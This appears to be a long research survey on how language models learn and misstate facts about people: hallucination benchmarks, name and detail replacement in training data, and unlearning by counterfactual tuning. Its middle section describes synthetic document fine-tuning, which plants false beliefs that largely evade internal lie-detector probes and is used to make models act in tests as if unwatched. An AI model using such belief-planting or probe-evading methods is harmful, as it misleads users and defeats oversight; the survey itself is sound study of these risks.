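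Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a small model learned from biographies of, typically, 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and location. The model learned in three stages. Very early on, it picked up how common each value was overall, such as which employers appeared most often. Its performance then stopped improving for a long period, and the length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was developing the internal machinery for passing information from a name to the place where a detail is needed. It began to connect particular people with their details only after the plateau.

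The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people it had never seen. For such people, the model does best by assigning each possible answer a probability equal to its overall frequency. With 100 equally common employers, that means 1 percent each, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the model instead puts 60 percent on one wrong employer and divides the rest equally among the other 99, its loss rises to about 5.5. A loss above 4.6 therefore indicates misplaced confidence.

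Soon after the plateau, the model's loss on people it had never seen rose above this baseline. It began to give confident wrong answers about them at about the same time as it began to give correct answers about people it had seen. This overconfidence goes beyond what the once-seen bound predicts, since a calibrated model would also guess but would give each guess a suitably low probability. The model was still less confident about people it had never seen than about those it had.

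When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it quickly lost much of what it had learned about the original people, well before it learned the new details. Mixing in some of the original biographies only partly prevented this. The result may matter for name replacement, because each surrogate name is in effect a new person. If it carries over, fine-tuning on pseudonymized records could make a model less accurate about real people without teaching it any false statements about them. But the experiment used accurate biographies of invented people and a much smaller model than any chatbot.

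### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to make them more reliable, and could in principle train them to respond "I don't know" when they lack an answer. Kalai and colleagues note that fabrication is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and responded "I don't know" when it found none would never fabricate anything. It would not be calibrated in their sense, but that would matter little to users.

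They argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has none. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit.

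They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points. A model with 80 percent confidence in its answer about Orrelby's employer would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it should abstain and score 0. With 95 percent confidence, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

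This argument about incentives is not based on an experiment, and the count of tests does not show how much fabrication the scoring causes. Some developers already train models to decline to answer. Google reported that including examples of refusals when training its Gemma 2 models improved their factual accuracy. The argument does explain why other pressures work against such training.

### A familiar name is not a known fact

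A model needs some internal signal that it lacks an answer to abstain at the right moment. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that are easier to interpret. Some patterns were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it could not. The same patterns distinguished known from unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. For example, one pattern for unknown names was active for the made-up player Wilson Brown but not for LeBron James.

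Changing these patterns changed the model's answers. The researchers asked the smallest Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and it declined some of them. Strengthening the pattern for unfamiliar names made it decline nearly all of them, and even decline to answer about a famous player. Removing that pattern sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the pattern for familiar names had a smaller effect, but could make the model invent facts about the nonexistent Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

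The researchers found these patterns in the model before it had any chat training, and the patterns still controlled refusals in the chat version. Training a model to decline to answer may therefore use its existing ability to recognize what is familiar.

That sense can mislead. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, seems to decline to answer by default, and recognizing a name suppresses that tendency. The model said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, who is famous in the field, it named a celebrated paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, but the model lacked the fact it needed and gave a plausible answer instead. In other cases, the surname alone might suggest a guess.

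Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and abstaining. Just before a model began its response, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention. The option with the higher score matched what the model then did about 98 percent of the time. On questions with no available answer, the models leaned towards answering in 27 percent of cases on average, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

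The researchers traced this to the order in which the parts of a model act. Parts that favour an answer act early and build up a lead, which the later parts that favour abstaining are often too weak to overturn. The models usually contained the information that something was missing, and a small added program that read the relevant parts was better than the models at deciding whether to answer. The test questions included some with no definite answer and some about passages that didn't contain the answer, but they were not specifically about people.

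Replacing a person's details but keeping their name doesn't make the name any less familiar to the model. Suppose Orrelby appears in hundreds of documents, each with a different false employer. Her name might become familiar enough that the model answers a question about where she works instead of declining, even though it hasn't learned her real employer. Deleting the documents would leave her name unfamiliar. None of these studies tested replaced data, so this is only an inference.

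### Measured rates for named people

In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which became a common measure of the accuracy of generated biographies. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. A language model splits a text into short separate claims, such as "Orrelby was born in 1968" and "Orrelby lives in Ludlow". A model then checks each claim against a reference source, usually Wikipedia. If the source supports six claims out of ten, the score is 60 percent.

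Min and colleagues reported that 58 percent of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT were supported, so about two in five were not. The supported share was lower for less well-known people. These figures are out of date because the models behind ChatGPT have changed many times since.

The automatic checking is also imperfect. Ramesh and colleagues had people check whether the source supported claims from generated articles about AI, and their verdicts agreed only modestly with the automatic ones. Agreement was between 0.23 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of human checkers scored 0.57 and 0.73 on the same task. The automatic checker was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

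OpenAI's PersonQA test consists of questions about people that can be answered from public facts. In April 2025, the company published these results for three of its models.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but also fabricated twice as often. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false. If the accuracy and fabrication rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37 percent of them and o3 to only 8 percent. Among the questions they answered, o1 was wrong about 25 percent of the time and o3 about 36 percent. Much of the increase in fabrication, but not all of it, would then come from o3 answering more questions.

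In a more recent study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four versions of the Polish model Bielik, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to say in one sentence who each of 126 athletes was. Of the athletes, 42 were famous, 42 were real but obscure, and 42 were invented. Each model answered five times about each athlete, which gave 2,520 answers in all.

Only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals and one more was hedged, so at least 837 of the 840 answers about invented athletes were unhedged assertions. Brzezinka did not grade the answers about obscure athletes, so the study gives no error rate for them. But Brzezinka chose athletes whom the models almost certainly could not describe accurately, and the models still answered.

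For the famous athletes, another language model judged whether all five answers were correct. Under strict grading, the four models, from smallest to largest, passed for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42. Strict grading counted some answers as wrong only because a length limit cut them off. Under a more lenient standard, which still penalized significant invented achievements, they passed for 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified a famous athlete correctly and then added a title the athlete had never won.

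Given one famous name and one invented name, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could still pick out the famous one at least 99 percent of the time in all four models. It was nearly perfect even on the smallest model, which failed the strict test for every athlete. It was much harder to predict from that activity whether an answer about a famous athlete would be correct. A model can therefore distinguish names it has seen in training from invented ones without being able to give the right facts about the people.

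Not all models refuse so rarely. Ferrando and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 2 chat model declined some questions about unfamiliar names even before they changed anything inside it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar will do so mostly for lesser-known people and things. Such a system would make fewer false claims about someone like Orrelby, but it would also give users fewer true answers about her.

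These rates can't be lined up to show whether models are improving, because they count different things.

| Test | What it counts | Effect of abstaining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Claims within a biography | Left out of the score | Mostly people with Wikipedia articles |
| PersonQA | Answers to questions | Lowers both correct and fabricated rates | People with publicly available facts |
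| Brzezinka, accuracy | Athletes with all five answers correct | Would count as a failure | Famous athletes |
| Brzezinka, refusals | Individual answers | Counted directly | Famous, obscure and invented athletes |

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about people, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30. It is wrong on 20 percent of all the questions but 29 percent of those it answered. If its developers then trained it to guess instead of abstaining, and 5 of the 30 guesses were right, its accuracy would rise from 50 to 55 percent, but its false answers would rise from 20 to 45. A test that reported only accuracy would show an improvement. FActScore has a different weakness because a two-line biography that makes only safe claims can score 100 percent.

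None of these figures comes from the strongest models of late 2026, and many chatbots now search the web, which changes both the number and the kind of errors. Nobody has a good baseline for private individuals, whose details developers most want to protect, because tests need reference facts to check against, and those exist mainly for people who are at least somewhat public.

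## What does a model learn from replaced details?

What a model learns from replaced text depends mainly on how often the same fake value recurs and whether the tool replaced the person's name or a detail about them. Part of this follows from simple arithmetic, and experiments with planted falsehoods test some of the rest.

### Ten documents about one person

Suppose Tamsin Orrelby's birth year, 1968, appears in only ten documents, and a tool replaces it. Imagine an ideal model that retains all ten documents and is perfectly calibrated, so the probability it gives each year equals the share of the documents that give that year. Everything in this example follows from those assumptions.

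If the tool writes 1974 in all ten documents, the model gives 1974 a probability close to 100 percent. It would have given the true year the same probability if the documents had kept it, so no one can detect the error from the model's probabilities.

If the tool writes a different false year in each document, each year gets about 10 percent. The usual measure of such uncertainty is entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

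entropy = −Σ p log₂ p = −10 × (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits

The table adds some other cases, including ones in which the tool misses a mention.

| Birth year in the ten documents | Most probable answer | Probability of the true year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true year every time | The true year | About 100% | About 0 bits |
| The same fake every time | The fake | About 0% | About 0 bits |
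| Ten different fakes | A tie between ten false years | About 0% | 3.32 bits |
| Nine different fakes, one missed original | A tie between ten years, one of them true | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| Nine identical fakes, one missed original | The fake | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| Ten blanks | The placeholder | About 0% | About 0 bits |

A model with 3.32 bits of uncertainty still answers with a specific year, whether the system picks the most probable answer or draws one at random according to the probabilities, because every candidate is a specific year. None of the ten documents follows Orrelby's name with a phrase such as "birth year unknown", so they don't teach the model to produce one. A reader also can't tell from the sentence "Tamsin Orrelby was born in 1981" whether the model gave 1981 a probability of 10 percent or 100 percent. Random surrogates therefore lower the model's confidence in any one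 value without training it to abstain.

The lower confidence could still help if the model is later trained to abstain when it is unsure. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 90 percent, a model with 10 percent confidence in its best answer has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points if it answers, so it should abstain. A model that saw the same fake ten times has an expected score of almost 1 point, so it should answer. This training could therefore prevent many of the errors that random surrogates cause, but not those from consistent ones.

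Missed mentions also affect what a model learns. If the tool replaces nine of ten mentions with different fake years and misses the tenth, the true year appears as often as each fake. If it misses two, the true year makes up 20 percent of the mentions and each fake 10 percent. But if the tool draws nine years at random from an 80-year span, there is a 37 percent chance that at least two are the same, and a fake year that appears twice would be more common than a true one that appears once.

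Ten blanks teach the model to produce a visible blank, which isn't the same as admitting ignorance.

Real models often fail to retain what ten documents say about an obscure person, and then guess the person's birth year from how common each year is overall. If 80 years were equally common, the model would give each a probability of 1.25 percent, which is an uncertainty of 6.32 bits, whether or not a tool had replaced the true year in the documents. Replacement may therefore change little for the people about whom models have learned the least.

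### What models do with conflicting values

Some of this can be tested, because researchers have trained models on text that contradicts itself. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had one biography, and the other half had two that disagreed about one detail, the person's university or employer.

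The researchers then measured uncertainty at successive layers, the stages through which a model processes its input. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty about the detail ended near 0 after training on text without contradictions. After training on text with contradictions, it rose towards 1 in the last few layers. If those figures are in bits, 1 is the uncertainty between two equally likely values. The other three models showed the same pattern.

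The models still gave answers. For 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people with conflicting biographies, depending on the model, they gave the second of the two values, about as many as chance would predict. In tests on real subjects that paired each original statement with an altered one, the models gave the altered version roughly half the time. These tests asked the model to complete a sentence such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", which leaves little room for abstaining. They are good evidence that conflicting text divides a model's confidence between the two versions, but weaker evidence that a chatbot would answer a question despite the conflict.

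Pham, Borkakoty and Hou suggest that models store the competing values separately and output whichever one the prompt activates more strongly. If so, a model trained on ten random birth years for Orrelby would learn several candidate answers, but not that her birth year is unknown.

Frequency doesn't always decide what a model learns. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some runs, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A model that only copied the frequencies would give right and wrong solutions equal probability in both cases.

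A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability against random errors and 49 percent against a consistent false rule. Models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 55 to 57 percent against random errors and 49 to 51 percent against consistent ones. On the main set of problems, models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the correct solution.

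Correct solutions kept their advantage even when random errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model preferred the correct one in 36 percent of comparisons, although only 20 percent of the solutions were correct. Consistent errors were much more damaging. When they made up 60 percent of the solutions, the model preferred the wrong solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent. Similarly, when nine mentions of a detail are replaced with the same fake and one original is missed, the model strongly prefers the fake.

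I don't expect the modest advantage over random errors to carry over to birth years. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from other problems, but it can't infer that Orrelby was born in 1968 unless other text narrows it down, such as an article that gives her age. Even a consistent error sometimes lost to the correct answer. This happened in a separate experiment with a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

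### Planting false facts about real people

Detail replacement puts false facts next to real names. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, did this to study how well a model can recover from bad training data. They collected 1,051 facts, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth, about 50 famous people and replaced some with plausible false ones. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. Each false fact appeared about 60 times in all. The researchers further trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these passages and asked it about the original facts.

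They also varied how much unrelated but true material the passages contained.

| Unrelated true facts per passage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| No training on false passages | 65.8% |
| 0 | 61.5% |
| 1 | 50.7% |
| 2 | 49.4% |
| 3 | 50.4% |
| 4 | 45.7% |
| 5 | 44.5% |

Passages made up only of false facts reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding five true facts about other subjects, such as countries and historical places, made the loss almost five times as large. The researchers were surprised, and suggest this happens because the extra material makes the passages longer and more varied. Worked examples in the prompts led the model to give a value each time, so the loss of accuracy was in effect a rise in false answers. With the most unrelated material, false answers rose from about 34 to 56 percent.

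This result matters for replacement because a web page with one fake detail is mostly unrelated true text. If the effect carries over, a fake employer in an otherwise accurate news article would do more harm than the same fake employer in a bare list. But the false facts in the experiment were consistent and repeated dozens of times. Random surrogates would not repeat the same false facts in this way, and most large corpora don't replace biographical facts.

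The model still contained the true facts. One unlearning method, which trains a model to make the corrupted passages less probable, restored accuracy to between 63 and 65 percent for each of the mixed sets without using any correct information. Llama had learned the truth about these famous people before the researchers planted the falsehoods. If a developer replaced Orrelby's details before the first stage of training, the model would never learn the true ones, so unlearning could not restore them.

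*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used invented people and events to test how varied text affects learning. The researchers mixed fictional news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents into ordinary web text, at about 5 percent of the training samples. The models got better at answering multiple-choice questions about the fiction. Structured lists of the same facts helped least, even though the models came close to memorizing them.

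The models also improved, though slightly less, on questions about fictional events that the researchers had left out of training. So some of the improvement must have come from learning what this kind of fiction is usually like, and the experiment couldn't separate that from learning individual facts. Replaced text could have a similar mixture of effects. A model might learn that Orrelby was born in 1974, or only which years the tool tends to insert.

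### How firmly a false fact can take hold

Since 2025, safety researchers have developed a stronger method for planting falsehoods, called synthetic document fine-tuning. They have one model write thousands of varied documents that treat a false claim as true, and then train another model on them. One purpose is to get a model to act during a test as it would if nobody were checking. Researchers often call the result a belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses the word to mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true.

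In the main study, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, usually one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents per claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were plausible, including the claim that a real golfer, Dustin Johnson, rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.

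The models learned the plausible claims thoroughly. They used the claims in practical tasks and in estimates that depended on them only indirectly, and usually kept asserting them through several rounds of argument with another model. A model agreed with the claims only slightly less when told that its recent training contained something false and that it should answer from common sense. Giving a different model more time to reason did not reliably help.

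Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model internally treated the planted claims as false. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The classifiers identified most of the planted falsehoods. Among the most plausible ones, however, they missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

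A fake birth year or employer for a private person is at least as plausible as these claims, and general knowledge usually doesn't contradict it, so it should be among the easiest falsehoods to plant. If a model learned such a fake well, a warning in the prompt or a lie detector of this kind probably wouldn't catch it.

The same study gives some support to the deduction that a model is much more likely to learn a surrogate repeated consistently than a series of random, conflicting ones. Slocum and colleagues began with synthetic documents that contradicted parts of the planted story and contained obvious signs of their origin, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" blanks. Making the documents agree with the story and state it more directly greatly strengthened the effect. Making them more realistic mattered much less, and attributing the claims to well-known institutions made no difference.

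However, the effect typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to appear, far more than the ten in the Orrelby example. The comparison is imperfect, because most of the planted claims had to displace something the model had already learned, while a fake detail about Orrelby would have nothing to displace. Rezaei and colleagues also did measurable damage with about 60 mentions of each false fact, though they only asked for the facts directly and did not test whether the model would use or defend them. Still, I doubt that a real model would learn a consistent fake from ten mentions with nearly the certainty of the ideal model. The people most at risk from detail replacement are probably those whose names appear hundreds or thousands of times.

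More recently, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to accept whatever false fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They used documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its fact. They then tested Qwen3-8B, their main model, on facts not included in its training. Before training, it answered simple questions as though the new fact were true, without citing the prompt, 9 percent of the time. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. The model also invented supporting details and in some answers dismissed the true account as outdated.

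Training on many falsehoods can therefore teach a model a general habit as well as the falsehoods. This habit depends on the prompt containing a false fact, and replacing details in the training data doesn't put one there. The older method, which plants one fact per model, had the different side effect of weakening the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones.

### When the fake is a name

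If every document about Orrelby calls her Clara Benwick, a model learns little more about Orrelby than it would if a developer had deleted the documents.

The risk shifts to any real person named Clara Benwick. If the documents accurately reported a crime, the model would associate the crime with the new name, because it cannot detect that a tool inserted the name.

To see how many people this could affect, take a population of 340 million, a first name that 1 percent of them have and a surname that 0.3 percent have. If first names and surnames were independent, the number of people with both would be:

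340,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 10,200

These shares are illustrative. Names are not independent, because people of the same age or family background tend to have similar ones, so the real number for a given pair could be much higher or lower.

With 10,200 namesakes, a false statement about "Michael Smith" hardly identifies anyone. Models already see text about many real people with such a name, so a few more records add little confusion. But name replacement often leaves other details, such as birth dates, unchanged. An 80-year span contains about 29,200 possible birth dates, so 10,200 people spread evenly across them would average 0.35 per date. There would be about a 30 percent chance that someone with the fake name also had the original person's birth date. A record that combined the fake name and real birth date with the original person's diagnosis would then appear to describe that namesake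 quite specifically.

A rare fake name is less likely to match a real person's, but if it did, anyone who searched for it would find the wrong person immediately. On the same assumptions, about one person would have both a first name shared by 0.01 percent of the population and a surname shared by 0.003 percent.

How the tool chooses names matters as much as how often they appear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' software discards its list of substitutes after each training sample, so Orrelby's ten documents could become documents about ten different people. Each namesake would be linked to only one document, which a model is less likely to learn. A tool that kept the same substitute for Orrelby across the corpus would link all ten documents to one namesake.

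### Surrogates that cluster on a few names

Some tools reuse the same fake names for many different people. In May 2026, *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* described this problem in a system that uses a small language model to invent substitutes. The prompt showed the model three examples of a real name and its replacement, and asked it to replace another name. In the first version, the examples were always the same, and the model replaced Chinese, Japanese and German names alike with "Alice Johnson", one of the replacements in the prompt.

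The developers then prepared separate examples for each language and varied which ones the model saw. The model now chose names that suited the language, but still very few of them. Across 160 English documents with 274 mentions of people, it used only ten different names, compared with 31 from the Faker library. The five most common were Jennifer Wong, Linda Vasquez, Michael O'Brien, David Kim and Priya Krishnamurthy. All five came from the prompt, where they were examples of names to replace.

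The developers calculate that copying of this kind limits the system to 12 to 16 names per language, however many documents it processes. If that limit held for a million mentions, each name would be used at least 62,500 times on average. The test documents were synthetic pay slips, tax forms, invoices and bank statements, so a model trained on such text could link a real David Kim to the salaries and debts of thousands of strangers. The developers did not test this by training a chatbot on the text. They expect larger sets of examples and more random choices to widen the range of names.

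Rezaei and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles an extreme version of this clustering. They replaced frequent names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five famous people. Every "John", for example, became "Nelson Mandela". The passages otherwise stayed the same, so the model was trained on many statements about other people under Mandela's name.

The model's accuracy on facts about the five people fell from 67.3 to 30.9 percent after training on this text. None of the three unlearning methods repaired the damage, leaving accuracy between 28 and 32 percent. This form of name replacement therefore harmed its targets more than planting specific false facts had, and the harm was harder to reverse. The experiment can't show how much harm an ordinary replacement tool would do, because it had only five targets and changed so many other people's names to theirs. It does show that collisions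 can damage a model's knowledge even of people it previously described fairly well.

Courts could create the same problem before anyone builds a training corpus, if they publish judgments with invented names for the parties, as Spanish courts may. Such a judgment would attach a real conviction or divorce to a name the person never had. A full invented name could point to an uninvolved person, while a first name alone, in the example above, would match 3.4 million people and point to nobody in particular. None of these experiments trained a model on such judgments.

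### The closest experiments to a direct test

No one appears to have run a direct test, which would involve training models on each version of the text and counting their false claims about real people. Such a test may exist under another name, since researchers variously call replacement anonymization, pseudonymization, de-identification, entity substitution or data corruption.

Krestnikov made the closest comparison of consistent and random replacement, also using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Software identified the names of people, places and other entities. One version of the text replaced each name with a random one of the same type. Another used the same substitution throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters on equal mixtures of original and altered text, then compared the probabilities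 they gave to the original and altered versions of 2,000 other paragraphs.

With consistent substitution, the models preferred the original in 46 to 49 percent of cases, so they had learned no preference for the truth. With random substitution, they preferred it in 70 to 72 percent. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this apparent advantage for random surrogates. A paragraph with eight names has an enormous number of possible random versions, and a model that only copied frequencies would give each of them almost no probability. The original would then be more probable in nearly every comparison, even if the model had no tendency to prefer true statements. The models were also tiny by current standards, and nobody asked them questions about the people named.

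In their main experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained models on text with numbered placeholders. They also trained some comparison models on text with shuffled entities, which is another kind of replacement. The shuffled-entity models did only slightly better than models trained on the original text, and the placeholder models did clearly better than both. The tests covered tasks such as answering questions from a supplied passage and checking claims against evidence, so a model could do well on them and still invent facts about people when it has no passage to consult.

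*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) anonymizes the inputs to finished models rather than their training data. This sharply reduced scores on a test that requires models to use retrieved documents. On another test, it improved the scores of several models, perhaps because a familiar name can prompt a model to recall the wrong facts. All the models had learned from text with the names still in it, so their errors aren't evidence of what they would have learned from training data with replaced details.

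## What happens when fake facts are used to make a model forget someone?

The closest evidence about real, named people comes from unlearning, in which developers change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Suppose Tamsin Orrelby asks a company to remove what its chatbot has learned about her. Retraining the model without the documents that mention her would be very expensive. A cheaper option is counterfactual tuning, which trains the existing model to give false answers in place of the true ones. Like detail replacement, this attaches invented details to a real name, but the model has already learned the true ones.

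### From Harry Potter to real people

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used a four-step method to try to make a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books.

1. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and phrases distinctive to the books, with a generic substitute for each. Harry became Jon, and Hogwarts became Mystic Academy.
2. The researchers ran the altered text through the original model and recorded its score for every possible next token. After "Jon studies", for instance, "magic" is no longer an obvious continuation.
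3. They trained a second copy of the model on the real books, so that it favoured Harry Potter material even more strongly. If this copy scored a token higher than the original model had, they lowered the token's score.
4. They trained the original model to predict the token that now had the highest score, but after the real text, with Harry's name in it.

The adjustment in the third step is:

new score = s − 5 × max(0, r − s)

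Here s is the original model's score on the altered text, and r is the second copy's score on the real text. If "magic" has an s of 7 and an r of 8, its score drops to 7 − 5 = 2. If "art" has an s and r of 6, its score stays at 6, so the model trains on "art".

The training reduced the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" from 22 percent to about zero. When the researchers asked who Harry Potter was, the model answered that he was "a British actor, writer, and director". The training targets came from the model's own predictions about generic names, not from a false biography that someone had written. With the true answer suppressed, the model produced a plausible answer instead.

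The model retained some knowledge of the books. It still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and could give the books' insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, adapted the method to real people. They built a benchmark from the Wikipedia pages of 100 people whom Llama 2 had already learned something about, excluding anyone whose page averaged 2,000 or more monthly views. To make the model forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they replaced his name in his article with another name, such as Paul Marston, and instructed the model to complete a passage about Marston. They then changed Marston's name back to Wattenbach's in the model's predictions and trained the model to make those predictions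 about Wattenbach.

Changing the name back mattered. When the researchers skipped this step and used famous stand-ins, a model asked for the actress Dany Robin's birth name gave Donald Trump's.

Liu and colleagues call the version with one stand-in WHP+. They also tested a version that averages the predictions for 20 stand-ins.

In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a more direct variant. GPT-4 writes several false answers, called inverted facts, to each question. They then measure how strongly the target model has memorized each answer and train it on those with the highest or lowest scores. They tested the method on fictitious authors, not real people. They prefer understandable false answers because they think answering "I don't know" would greatly harm the user experience, but they acknowledge that their method may increase fabrication.

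### Testing the methods on ten people

In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) examined how such training affects a model's answers. They took ten people from the Wikipedia benchmark and trained models to forget them two at a time. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and repeated some tests on Qwen2.5-7B.

Their version of WHP+ starts with passages that the original model generates about unrelated people. They insert the target's name into these passages and train a copy of the model to reproduce the original's probabilities at each token. If the target were Orrelby, the copy might learn from a detailed biography of a Canadian botanist with Orrelby's name in it.

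They compared this with their own method, DF-MCQ, which doesn't supply a substitute biography. It generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each target and trains the model to give every option the same probability. With five options, the quantity it minimizes is, in bits:

loss = log₂ 5 − entropy of the model's choice

A model that assigns 90 percent probability to the true answer and 2.5 percent to each of the other four has an entropy of about 0.67 bits, so its loss is 2.32 − 0.67 = 1.65. If every option has 20 percent, the loss is zero. A second term keeps the model's answers about 100 celebrities close to what they were, so that it doesn't learn to spread probability evenly across the options for every question.

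The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions about the targets. They measured how often the models abstained and how much the wording of their answers overlapped with the true answers.

| Model | Llama: abstained | Llama: overlap | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 53.04 | 0% | 51.86 |
| After WHP+ | 9.23% | 21.01 | 12.26% | 28.23 |
| After DF-MCQ | 92.72% | 10.70 | 88.17% | 17.48 |

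After WHP+, Llama responded that Benedetto Varchi, an Italian Renaissance historian and poet, was born in New York City, and that Wattenbach, a history professor in Berlin, was Chancellor of Germany. After DF-MCQ, the model responded that it couldn't find any information on either man.

Training with WHP+ therefore made Llama's answers much less accurate but barely increased how often it abstained. That is close to the harm that critics of detail replacement fear. However, Sun and colleagues did not count false answers, so the fabrication rate is known only to be at most 91 percent, the share of questions on which the model did not abstain. The overlap scores don't show how many answers were false, because a wrong answer that repeats words from the question can still overlap with the true one.

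The abstention rate for DF-MCQ also depends partly on tuning. After each round of training, the researchers prompted the model for a passage about the target, and they adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, until the model declined to write one. They produced abstention without training on refusals, but their results don't show how reliably the method would do so without that adjustment.

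### A model that agrees with everything

Sun and colleagues next turned the facts into yes-or-no questions, such as whether Wattenbach was born in Geneva. They used 23 true claims and 522 false ones. Of the false claims, 291 used details from the passages WHP+ had trained on, and 231 used other details. DF-MCQ tends to abstain on such questions, so they also instructed that model to answer yes or no.

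| Llama model | True claims accepted | False claims from the passages rejected | Other false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 69.56% | 52.28% |
| After WHP+ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After DF-MCQ | 77.60% | 41.90% | 34.46% |

After WHP+, the model answered yes to every claim about the targets, including the 231 false ones that its training had never suggested, so it had not just learned particular falsehoods. It did not do this for other people, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to answer yes as a shortcut whenever a target's name appeared.

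The model also gave "yes" almost the same probability whether a claim was true or false. If its uncertainty was similar across questions, the average the researchers report implies a probability of roughly 85 percent for true claims and 82 percent for false ones. Anyone who used yes-or-no questions to check a rumour about Varchi would have had it confirmed whether or not it was true.

Even the original model failed to reject about 30 percent of the false claims from the passages and 48 percent of the other false claims, so WHP+ made an existing tendency to agree much worse. DF-MCQ did not remove this tendency. When forced to choose, the DF-MCQ model also got most of the false claims wrong, although its probabilities were closer to even.

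Sun and colleagues then varied the learning rate and the number of substitute passages. The settings that hid the true answers better, measured by lower overlap on the open-ended questions, also produced more yes answers to false claims (correlation 0.84). Larger updates and more passages change the model more, which could have caused both effects, so the correlation doesn't establish that hiding a fact inevitably makes a model answer yes to false claims. Still, none of the evidence suggests that more training on the substitutes would have fixed the problem.

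### How much of the truth survived?

Multiple-choice questions tested whether the true answer was still recoverable. Each question had five options, including the true answer and one false answer from the WHP+ passages, so random guessing would score 20 percent. Llama's accuracy fell from 74.26 percent to 36.73 percent with WHP+ and to 18.86 percent with DF-MCQ.

The average after WHP+ conceals large differences among the five pairs of people.

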